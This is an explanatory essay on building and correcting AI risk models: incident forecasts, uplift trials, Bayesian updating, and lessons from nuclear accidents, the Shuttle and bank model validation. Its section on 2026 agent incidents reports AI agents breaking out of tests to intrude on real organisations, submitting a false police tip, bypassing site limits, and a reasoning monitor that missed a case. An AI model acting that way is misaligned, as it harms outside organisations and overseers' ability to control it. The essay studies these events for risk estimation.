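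Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal errors in the graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they miss half of all lies, the forecast and measured rates can still match while both are half the true rate. For some behaviours, the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, and future models could learn to write reasoning that reveals little. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Extreme-value forecasting is meant to estimate the rates of these rarer behaviours, but its errors are much larger.

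### A forecast of recorded incidents

In November 2025, a team at a hackathon forecast that the number of incidents recorded each year in the AI Incident Database would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. Its median forecast for 2030 was 1,902 incidents, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team used Poisson regression, which in simplified form fits

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021

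When the logarithm of the count follows a straight line, the count grows by a constant percentage each year. The third term makes the line steeper from 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster. The team also gave recent years more weight.

The team backtested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, using only data from before each year. They compared these forecasts with a simple baseline, which was the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

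| Year | Recorded incidents | Regression error | Simple rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The rival was closer in two of the three years, and the regression was closer on average only because of 2024. The team argues that accuracy matters most when incidents surge, which may be right, but one surge is little evidence that the model will predict the next. All three regression forecasts were also too low. The forecast for 2023 was 120, and a Poisson model with that average gives less than a 1% chance of 149 or more. The team's final intervals allow for extra variation.

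Hindsight helped the model in several ways. The steeper line from 2021 reflects a rise that a forecaster at the end of 2021 could hardly have identified. The team also appears to have used the 2025 version of the database, which includes older incidents that editors added later. Weekly copies going back to March 2021 would show what forecasters could have known at the time. Finally, the team chose the width of its 90% intervals so that all three test years fell inside, so those years can't show whether the intervals are calibrated. Even without that adjustment, intervals that truly cover only 50% of outcomes would include all three years one time in eight.

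The forecast for 2025, the first year outside the backtest, was 302 incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 362, and TechRound, citing a review by Cybernews, reports 346. The forecast was therefore 13 to 17% too low, the fourth underestimate in a row.

The incident count used as the outcome can still change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing. The backtest uses a total of 215 for 2024, while Help Net Security reports 233. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026, at least 37 of which concern events from 2025. A forecaster should therefore state in advance the date on which they will take the count.

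The forecast for 2026 is 438. The database added 257 entries between February and July, a pace of just over 500 a year, but these include older events. Atherton says reports about an election in Kosovo led him to search for earlier incidents there, which produced a cluster of entries. He cautions against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

The headline multiple depends on the starting point. It divides the 2030 range by 215, the backtest's count for 2024. The same range is 3.5 to 7 times the 362 incidents reported for 2025. The team also set up the model so that yearly totals can't fall, so the direction of the forecast is partly an assumption. The team says the model forecasts recorded incidents, not harm.

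The model predicted that misuse by malicious actors would grow fastest. In incident classifications from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of fraud and scams did rise every year from 2021 to 2025, but the model's data already covered most of those years.

### When the catastrophe has not happened

The worst events have no record to backtest a model against. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model's purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. As partial substitutes, they suggest examining how the model behaves when its inputs change and testing individual parts of it.

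Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and measures how much the result changes. In a model that only multiplies, an input's effect depends on the ratio between the high and low ends of its plausible range. Suppose criminal groups might make 10 to 40 attempts a year, and an attack might cause $180,000 to $240,000 in losses. Going from the low end to the high end raises the expected loss fourfold for the number of attempts, but only by a third for the loss per attack. The modeller should therefore research the number of attempts first.

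In models that do more than multiply, an input's effect can depend on the values of the others. Shapley values deal with this by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different panels supply the estimates. If the ranking changes with each panel, the modeller can't tell which input most needs better data.

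They also argue that agreement between models on which safeguard is best may matter more than accurately estimating the total damage. Suppose two safeguards cost the same and prevent 50% and 20% of the losses from the same ransomware attacks. The first is better whether those losses are $5 million a year or $500 million, because both reductions are percentages of the same total.

When safeguards address different dangers, their ranking can depend on a probability that nobody can check. If one safeguard prevents half of a $57 million yearly loss from ransomware and another prevents half the loss from a possible $10 billion catastrophe, the second prevents more expected loss only if the catastrophe's yearly probability is above 0.57%.

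A stable result can still be wrong, because a bias that every panel shares may leave both the order of importance and the ranking of safeguards unchanged. Detecting such an error requires data from outside the model.

### A laboratory test of one parameter

Randomised trials can supply such data for uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions or protocols.

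The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The observed uplift, which is the ratio of these two rates, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power. If language models doubled a 6.6% success rate, a trial of this size would have had roughly a 30% chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would have required at least 250 people in each group.

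Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, including the two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian model. The estimated uplift for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than the main outcome. The data on partial progress also suggest uplift, since the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

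The pooled interval makes uplifts above 2.62 unlikely, which counts against a risk model that assumes a fivefold or tenfold uplift for novices with mid-2025 systems. It is compatible with no effect, a doubling, or a slight hindrance. If novices without AI would cause $20 million of expected harm a year, AI would add $8.4 million at the central estimate and $32.4 million at the upper limit, but would prevent $5.2 million at the lower limit. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and removes half of the added harm would lose money at the central estimate and pay for itself at the upper limit.

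A modeller also can't apply the figure for one task to every step of an attack. Multiplying an uplift of 1.42 across three steps would give 2.86, but Hong and colleagues' model estimates an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an upper limit of 2.35.

The result applies to novices working alone for eight weeks with AI systems that newer ones have since surpassed. It doesn't set an upper limit on the uplift for a trained biologist or for someone using a 2026 model. Later trials may also have trouble finding a comparison group that works without AI. Four of the 76 people in the internet group in this trial said they had occasionally used AI tools for the study, although excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Jackson and colleagues expect a similar problem in cybersecurity, as attacks carried out without AI become hard to identify.

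They recommend comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. A modeller who had written down an uplift of 5 would learn from this trial that the figure was probably too high. A modeller who waits for the trial and enters 1.42 has a better input, but needs another trial to test it.

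## Correcting a model when evidence disagrees with it

When outcomes don't match a forecast, the modeller has to decide which number to change and by how much. The work goes best in a fixed order:

1. Check the data.
2. Find the input that is wrong.
3. Update that input.
4. Rerun the decision that depends on it.
5. Record what changed and why.

Checking the data comes first because a rise in recorded incidents may only reflect better reporting. Abraham and colleagues correct for reporting delay, then exposure, then media attention (using Google search trends) before looking for a shift in the rate.

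Skipping the second step can make the next forecast worse. Suppose a model assumed 5 million agent-hours and two incidents per million hours, so it forecast 10 incidents, but 30 occurred. If usage logs show that agents worked 15 million hours, the model had the right base rate but underestimated exposure. A modeller who triples the base rate anyway, then enters the correct exposure next year, will forecast 90 incidents when we should expect 30.

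When one input is wrong, others often are too. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the other steps. If the success probability for one step was too low, the modeller should recheck the rest. This takes some effort, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten form 45.

### How far to move the estimate

Suppose the prior for some type of incident is worth 2 events in 10 model-years, or 0.2 a year, and three incidents then happen in one model-year. The gamma-Poisson formula adds the new events and the new time to the old:

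(2 + 3) / (10 + 1) = 0.45 a year

This is a weighted average of the old rate (0.2) and the new one (3), in which the old rate gets 10/11 of the weight. If the modeller thinks the old evidence is only a fifth as relevant as it looks, the prior shrinks to 0.4 events in 2 model-years:

(0.4 + 3) / (2 + 1) = 1.13 a year

The old rate now gets two thirds of the weight, and the estimate is two and a half times as high, but the formula gives no way to tell which estimate is right.

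The best guide to the weight is the share of the old evidence that comes from systems like the current one. If only 2 of the 10 model-years come from systems that could run code and use the internet, a weight of one fifth is reasonable for incidents that require those abilities. The modeller can also check how likely the new data were under the full prior. The chance of three or more incidents in a year was about 0.3%, which suggests that the prior describes something other than the current system. If the record is long, the modeller can try several weights on past years and keep the one that forecast best.

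Choosing the weight after seeing the three incidents is risky, because a modeller can get any figure between 0.2 and 3 by changing the weight. A modeller who hasn't fixed the weight beforehand should show the results for several weights.

The choice of weight may not change the decision. The $40 million safeguard breaks even at a 0.8% yearly chance of a $10 billion incident. If one in 50 smaller incidents becomes that large, the old rate of 0.2 a year implies a 0.4% chance, so the developer rejected the safeguard. The updated rates imply 0.9% and 2.3%, so the developer should buy it with either weight. If only one in 100 becomes that large, the two weights give 0.45% and 1.1% and lead to opposite decisions. Studying how often smaller incidents become catastrophes would then be more useful than arguing about the prior.

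### When old data mislead

Old data cause a predictable error when the rate is changing. If a rate doubles every six months, its current value is about three times its average over the past two years:

current value / two-year average = (4 × ln 2) / (1 − 1/16) ≈ 3.0

The 4 is the number of doublings in two years, and 1/16 is the starting rate as a fraction of the current rate. An insurer that uses the two-year average to set a price for the coming year is even further off, because the rate keeps rising. The coming year's average rate will be about 6.4 times the two-year average.

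Trout and colleagues warn that insurers' data on AI losses will quickly lose value because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If incident rates rose at that pace, which they may not, the current rate would be 4.2 times the average over the past two years. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partly replace loss records with performance test results when setting prices.

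A modeller can allow for a changing incident rate in several ways. Age-weighting counts recent data more heavily than old data. A change-point model estimates when the rate jumped and uses only the data since the last jump. A trend term assumes the rate grows or shrinks by a constant percentage and extends that into the future. In the invented records below, exposure is constant and 30 incidents occur over four half-years. The age-weighted column gives each half-year half the weight of the one after it.

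| What happened | Incidents per half-year | Plain average | Age-weighted | Change-point | Trend | Next half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| One lasting jump | 4, 4, 11, 11 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 11 | 18 | 11 |
| One burst from a flaw, since fixed | 4, 4, 4, 18 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 18 | 28 | 4 |

The trend term forecasts the doubling correctly, but its forecast after the burst is seven times too high, and the plain average comes closest there. Age-weighting is never the best or worst of the four methods, so it is a sensible default when the modeller doesn't know why the rate changed. Four data points can't show the reason, so the modeller has to look for a cause, such as a new product or a flaw that engineers have since repaired.

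Abraham and colleagues chose their methods for similar reasons. They used a change-point algorithm for deepfakes, where the risk seemed to shift permanently. The algorithm splits the record wherever doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty. They used a hidden Markov model for autonomous vehicles, where risk rose and fell repeatedly. This model estimates the probability that each month belongs to each of several recurring states. They concluded that such models weren't good enough alone, and that a panel of experts should use them as one input to its judgement.

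### What happened to nuclear accident rates after Fukushima

Nuclear statisticians faced the same choices after March 2011, when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, estimated the rate of core meltdowns per million reactor-years with and without the new accident. Their list had ten accidents since 1959, counting Fukushima as one.

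| Model | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2011 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 618 | 666 | 8% |
| Constant rate, with an engineering estimate as prior | 407 | 439 | 8% |
| Time trend | 9.7 | 32 | 3.3-fold |
| Age-weighted | 44 | 1,950 | 44-fold |

The first two estimates hardly change because one more accident makes little difference to a record of about 14,500 reactor-years, in which a reactor from the 1960s counts the same as a modern one. In the trend model, the accident rate falls by 11% a year, and by 2010 it was so low that a single accident more than tripled it. The age-weighted model multiplies the weight of earlier evidence by 0.81 each year, so evidence loses half its weight in about 3.4 years. By 2011, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 counted for less than 1% of its original weight.

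The 44-fold figure is probably wrong. The paper's abstract gives a factor of ten, and its updating rule gives roughly the same result. With 433 reactors and a yearly discount factor of 0.81, the discounted exposure settles at about 2,300 reactor-years. One accident then adds about 430 per million reactor-years to a rate that was 44, increasing it roughly tenfold.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that a large revision is justified because the accident exposed faults other plants may share. The operator had ignored evidence about tsunamis that emerged after the plant was built, and the regulator was too close to the industry to insist that it act on that evidence. This is a good argument for giving an event extra weight, and it also applies to AI. An incident caused by a common training method is much stronger evidence about the risk at other companies than one caused by a single engineer's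 typing error.

Their statistical case is weaker. They reject the assumption that accidents are independent, but nine of the ten had happened by 1989. With so few accidents, it is hard to tell whether old evidence has lost its relevance or reactors have steadily become safer. They also acknowledge that the accidents had different causes and consequences. The count is open to dispute too. If Fukushima counts as three meltdowns, the constant-rate estimate rises by about 30% instead of 8%. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a narrower definition and finds three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or 200 to 500 per million reactor-years.

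A more basic objection comes from Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*. Past frequencies aren't probabilities, they argue, because reactors and regulators differ and each accident changes safety standards. Engineering estimates have the opposite fault, since they assume that operators follow every rule and that engineers have thought of everything. For a large release of radiation, the two sources differ by a factor of 1,000. Bizet and Lévêque therefore keep both and weight the expected costs:

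expected cost = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

With their figures, the worst case is about €20.6 million per reactor-year and the best about €20,600. Even an α of 0.1 gives €2.1 million, a hundred times the best case. The method makes the disagreement visible, but the result depends heavily on α, much as it previously did on the weight of the prior.

A model's estimate of the size of losses may need correcting as well as its estimate of their frequency. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyses 174 nuclear incidents and accidents and finds that their rate fell markedly after Chernobyl, to between 0.002 and 0.003 per plant per year. The distribution of damage had changed earlier, soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the data, so it mattered more as evidence about the size of losses than about their frequency.

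### Overcorrecting after a vivid event

Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper article put the risk of a nuclear accident in Europe over the next 30 years at more than 100%. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, the article divided four reactor explosions (one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years. The result, about 1.2, is the expected number of accidents, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the chance to 46%, which still assumes that modern European reactors are as dangerous as the historical average.

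Headline multiples need the same care. SciTechDaily reported Max Planck Institute calculations that meltdowns may occur every 10 to 20 years, 200 times more often than previously estimated. For 433 reactors, that is 115 to 231 meltdowns per million reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite a 2008 American industry estimate of 20 per million for US plants. The new rate is only 6 to 12 times that estimate.

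Bizet and Lévêque note that people overestimate the probability of rare events and of dreadful ones, and that nuclear accidents are both. Updating a model only after an incident also biases its estimate upward. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 a year, the prior is again worth 2 events in 10 years, and two incidents occur over the next ten years. A modeller who counts every year gets 4/20, or 0.2. One who updates only in the two years with an incident leaves out the eight years without one and gets 4/12, or 0.33.

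### The agent incidents of 2026

AI developers also had a series of vivid events in 2026, and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the main ones. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed intrusions into three organisations during its own tests, Meta disclosed one, and Google confirmed three. A modeller might enter these into the formula as eight events.

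The eight events aren't independent. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests at Meta and Google, and its spokesperson traced the Meta case to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. As with other clustered incidents, the modeller should count flaws rather than intrusions.

Reporting also changed after the Hugging Face breach. Developers began searching their old records, so some of the rise in known incidents reflects the search. The Google intrusions dated from May and became public in September. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, India's computer emergency team found that the developers discovered every case and none of the affected Indian organisations had noticed the agents' access. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's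 list of 59 agent incidents, where the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the list can't include undisclosed incidents. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, which makes it hard for outsiders to find the faulty input.

To locate that input, it helps to split the number of intrusions into terms:

intrusions = test runs × chance that real systems are reachable × chance that the agent attacks one × chance that nothing stops it

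Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, since a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In September, Anthropic revised this account. It now thinks its models also explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. Better network isolation reduces the second term of the equation, which covers the configuration error, but not the third, which covers the models' behavior.

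The exposure changed even more. The first review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million. To estimate the chance that an agent attacks when it can, the right denominator is the number of runs in which the agent had orders to attack something and could reach real systems, and neither figure uses it. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

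The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured something closer to the third term. Of its 122 runs, 10 (8%) contained unsanctioned actions, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14%. This interval assumes the runs are independent and should be wider if they repeat a few similar tasks.

A modeller can't use that 8% as the rate for deployed agents. Such tests measure what a model can do, so testers usually switch off the safeguards that ship with the product, which sets the last term of the equation to 1. They also give the agent tasks that most customers never would. Suppose customers run 10 million agent sessions a year, 1% of them resemble the test, and safeguards stop 90% of unsanctioned actions. The forecast is then

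10 million × 1% × 8% × 10% = 800 a year

The estimate ranges from 400 to 1,400 across UK AISI's interval, and falls to 80 if safeguards stop 99%. It therefore depends more on the two invented inputs than on the measured one.

In Anthropic's checks, the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three intrusions it studied in depth, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. The behaviour and the safeguard's failure had the same cause, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the chance that both occur. Deployment can also be more dangerous than testing in some ways, because internet access is normal and some users want the agent to do harm.

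Newer models may already have a different rate. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

More incidents came to light in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted a false tip to a police website on 18 July, 83 days earlier. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents from another organisation's safety test probed its site without reaching private data. These add to the evidence on how agents behave in tests. Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) describes a breach under investigation in Spain. If investigators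 confirm that an agent was involved, that breach may instead be evidence of how often criminals use agents.

The response to an incident also changes the rate of later incidents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for internal evaluations. The summer's incidents should raise the estimated rate for past tests, but a forecast of next year's intrusions at Anthropic should let the rate change at the date of the cut.

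### When to update

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates, and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. Their examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and a core assumption that turns out to be false. A risk model updated only every January can be wrong for most of a year, and in a year with little new evidence the review may waste effort.

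A trigger needs a threshold. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derives one for business forecasting models, which amounts to updating when

probability that the rate has shifted > cost of updating / cost of staying wrong

Suppose a review costs $100,000 and the next scheduled one is three months away. Wrongly rejecting the $40 million safeguard costs the developer $60 million a year, so waiting costs $15 million. The threshold for reviewing early is $100,000 divided by $15 million, or about 0.7%, so even a faint suspicion that the model is wrong justifies a review now. A review can wait for its scheduled date if it couldn't change any decision.

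The probability that the incident rate has shifted depends on the circumstances as well as the number of incidents. Five incidents against a forecast of two favour a doubled rate by a factor of 4.3. If the modeller gave a shift a 5% chance beforehand, its probability rises to 18%. In the month after a major release, when the prior chance might be 25%, it rises to 59%. Katz recommends requiring less evidence in such periods and more in quiet ones. He also suggests running a simple second model on recent data alone. If it forecasts much better than the main model, the world has probably changed, but if both forecast badly, the data may be wrong.

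Triggers for revising a model tend to be bad news, so a modeller who relies on them alone will repeat the error of leaving out quiet years. A short scheduled review, perhaps every quarter, can add the exposure from periods without incidents.

### A register of assumptions

A trigger works only if somebody knows which inputs the news affects. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the modeller's confidence in them. The record is more useful if it also includes what would overturn each assumption and which decision depends on it. The entries below are invented.

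| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Review if | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 incidents per model-year | 5 events in 11 model-years | low | a new model can use more tools | whether to buy the $40 million safeguard |
| 1 in 50 incidents becomes a catastrophe | staged tests, March | low | monitoring changes | same |
| Filters check all conversations | design document | high | any traffic bypasses the filters | whether to release the model |

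People rarely write down assumptions like the one in the last row. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so a modeller who looked for flagged conversations would have found none and might have taken that as good news. A better check is to send harmless test messages through every route and see whether the filter blocks them as it should.

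A small gap in filter coverage can account for most of the harmful requests that get through. If filters stop 99% of the harmful requests they check but 5% of traffic bypasses them, nearly 6% of harmful requests get through instead of 1%.

The register should keep old values alongside new ones, with the date and reason for each change. A later reviewer can then backtest the forecasts as they stood at the time. The history can also reveal a bias if revisions of a rate keep moving in the same direction.

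## Why wrong inputs persist and who can check them

A register of assumptions helps only if someone checks the entries and has no reason to leave errors in place. Otherwise a wrong number can stay in use for years, even in an organisation full of capable engineers.

### The Space Shuttle's two failure rates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Space Shuttle Challenger accident that killed all seven people on board. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman (1986) found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose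 only one.

Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and the 24 safe flights before it couldn't settle the disagreement. That safe record was almost certain if the managers' figure was right and had a 79% chance if the engineers' figure was right, so it favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3. The loss then favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. When the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk of losing a Shuttle at each stage of the programme. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, a run of 24 safe flights has only an 8% chance, so NASA had been lucky. Over the whole programme, it lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

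Feynman found that the standards for certifying a Shuttle as ready to fly often loosened gradually. When a Shuttle flew with a known fault and came back, managers took this as evidence that the fault was acceptable. On flights before the Challenger disaster, the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets had eroded a third of the way to failure, and officials claimed this gave them a safety factor of three. But the engineers had designed the seals not to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts Feynman's view that the officials had "fooled themselves". An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted every escape attempt that its safeguards stopped as proof that the safeguards were good enough.

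Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government so that it kept funding NASA, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers. If managers deliberately understate the risk, someone else has to estimate it. If they don't know what the engineers think, it may be enough to send the engineers' estimates to senior managers unaltered.

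### How one number ends up in many models

A modeller who needs a success rate for some attack will often copy it from an earlier model, because a new expert panel can take a month. If ten models use the same 5% and the true figure is 8%, all ten are too low, and their agreement makes the 5% look well supported. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several models with different assumptions, and gaining confidence when they agree. They also raise the possibility of standard components that many teams could reuse. Reuse would make agreement between models less reliable as evidence unless modellers keep track of which numbers their models share.

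Limits on acceptable risk spread in the same way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed such limits in other industries and concluded that most regulators appear to have copied them from elsewhere. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Agreement on the individual limit is therefore weak evidence that regulators worked it out for their own industries.

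Corrections spread more slowly than the original number because whoever finds the mistake rarely knows who copied it. A modeller can help corrections spread by recording where each number first came from, as well as the latest paper to use it.

Errors also persist because the relevant data are private. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A forecast of AI-assisted attacks needs both kinds of information, so each side has to guess what it doesn't know, and neither can easily check the other's guesses.

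### Who gains from a low or a high number

A developer with a low risk estimate can release its system sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to play down their systems' risks. Sometimes a high estimate is more useful to developers, because it makes the product sound powerful or supports rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

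An insurer that underestimates risk eventually pays for it in claims, so it has more reason than most to get the number right. But the claims may come years after the sale, and until then competition pushes prices down. Suppose five insurers make independent, unbiased estimates of a client's expected loss, each with a standard error of 30%, and the client buys from the cheapest. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is 35% below the true expected loss, so the winning insurer has usually set its price too low.

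There are signs that insurers underestimate AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in older cyber and liability policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The contrast between the surveys is only suggestive, because they asked different people different questions, and a company's controls can be adequate without being mature. However, an insurer may prefer a high estimate, for example to justify excluding AI from a policy or charging more for it.

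A company that tests AI systems for a fee may soften its findings to keep the client, while one that depends on donations or publicity may benefit from alarming results. Campaigners for strict rules gain from high estimates, and their opponents gain from low ones. Both can quote a real expert when published estimates range from 0.02% to 2%.

An estimator's incentive to report a particular number is a reason to check that number, but it isn't evidence that the number is wrong. A reviewer with little time can start by looking for errors that would have had no bad consequences for the estimator.

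### Thresholds and artificially low estimates

A risk threshold is a limit on how probable a given harm may be before a developer has to act. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold gives the developer a stronger reason to produce a low estimate, because the estimate affects whether a release can go ahead. Risk estimates involve so much judgement that a company can often make the result it wants look plausible. Suppose the limit is 1% and an honest estimate is 1.2%. Lowering four parameters by 5% each brings the estimate down to 0.98%, and few reviewers would object to a 5% change in numbers this uncertain.

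A developer can also get under the limit without changing any estimate, by splitting a danger into parts. Three dangers with a probability of 0.5% each would all pass a 1% limit, although together they come to about 1.5%. For rocket launches, US regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later simplified this to one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which also removes any advantage from splitting.

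A developer can also lower its risk estimate through its choice of baseline. If it assumes that attackers can already use its competitors' systems, its own system may seem to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

They still favour thresholds, because without one a company can estimate the risk first and then argue that whatever it found is acceptable. Setting a limit in advance prevents this and makes it harder to ignore an estimate. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also help a company divide its safety budget sensibly between different risks, such as cyber and biological ones. Developers remain free to find better or cheaper ways to stay below the limit.

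Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Risk thresholds would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are test results at which a developer must add safeguards. A company that crosses a risk threshold might also have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This limited role leaves less to gain from skewing any one estimate. But if a capability threshold is based on an estimate that is too low, it will be too lax for every model the developer tests against it.

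To keep the estimates unbiased, regulators could check them or require companies to use outside assessors, each of whom judges only one part of the question. For a biological attack, five assessors might separately estimate how much AI helps an attacker form the idea, acquire the agent, grow it, prepare it and release it. No single assessor could then control the overall estimate. This helps little if the company picks all five, because if each estimate is 10% too low, the overall estimate is 41% too low when they are multiplied together.

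### Independent validation at banks

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation that helps a developer build its risk model should not audit that model later. Some wanted developers to build at least the basic model and outside evaluators to challenge it using their own information. Their paper also lists random assignment of evaluators as a research topic, since it would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones.

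Banks have worked with similar principles since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the danger that a bank's models mislead it. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", in which objective and informed people look for a model's limitations and get them fixed. These people need the right incentives, which they lack if their bonuses depend on the trading desk, as well as competence and enough influence that managers can't ignore them. NASA's engineers could estimate the Shuttle's risk much better than their managers did, but they had too little influence.

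The guidance didn't prevent JPMorgan's "London Whale" failure less than a year later. Traders changed a model to reduce the risk it reported, according to Osterrieder's *Model Risk Governance* (2025). The model calculated value at risk, a loss that a bank should exceed only on rare days. The bank lost about $6 billion in 2012. Its own inquiry found that a spreadsheet in the new model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. If the mistake had doubled the reported risk instead, the traders would have had a strong reason to look for it.

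US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and adds detail that would also suit AI risk models. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If they can't wait, they should tell users about its limitations and consider restricting its use. They should also assess their models together, because a shared assumption or data source can make several fail at once. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, comparing its results with outcomes helps show how good that judgement was.

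In other respects the new guidance requires little of banks. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and its definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Multiplying a base rate by exposure therefore doesn't count as a model, even though a wrong base rate does as much damage in a spreadsheet as in a simulation. An AI developer that adopted the guidance should drop this exception.

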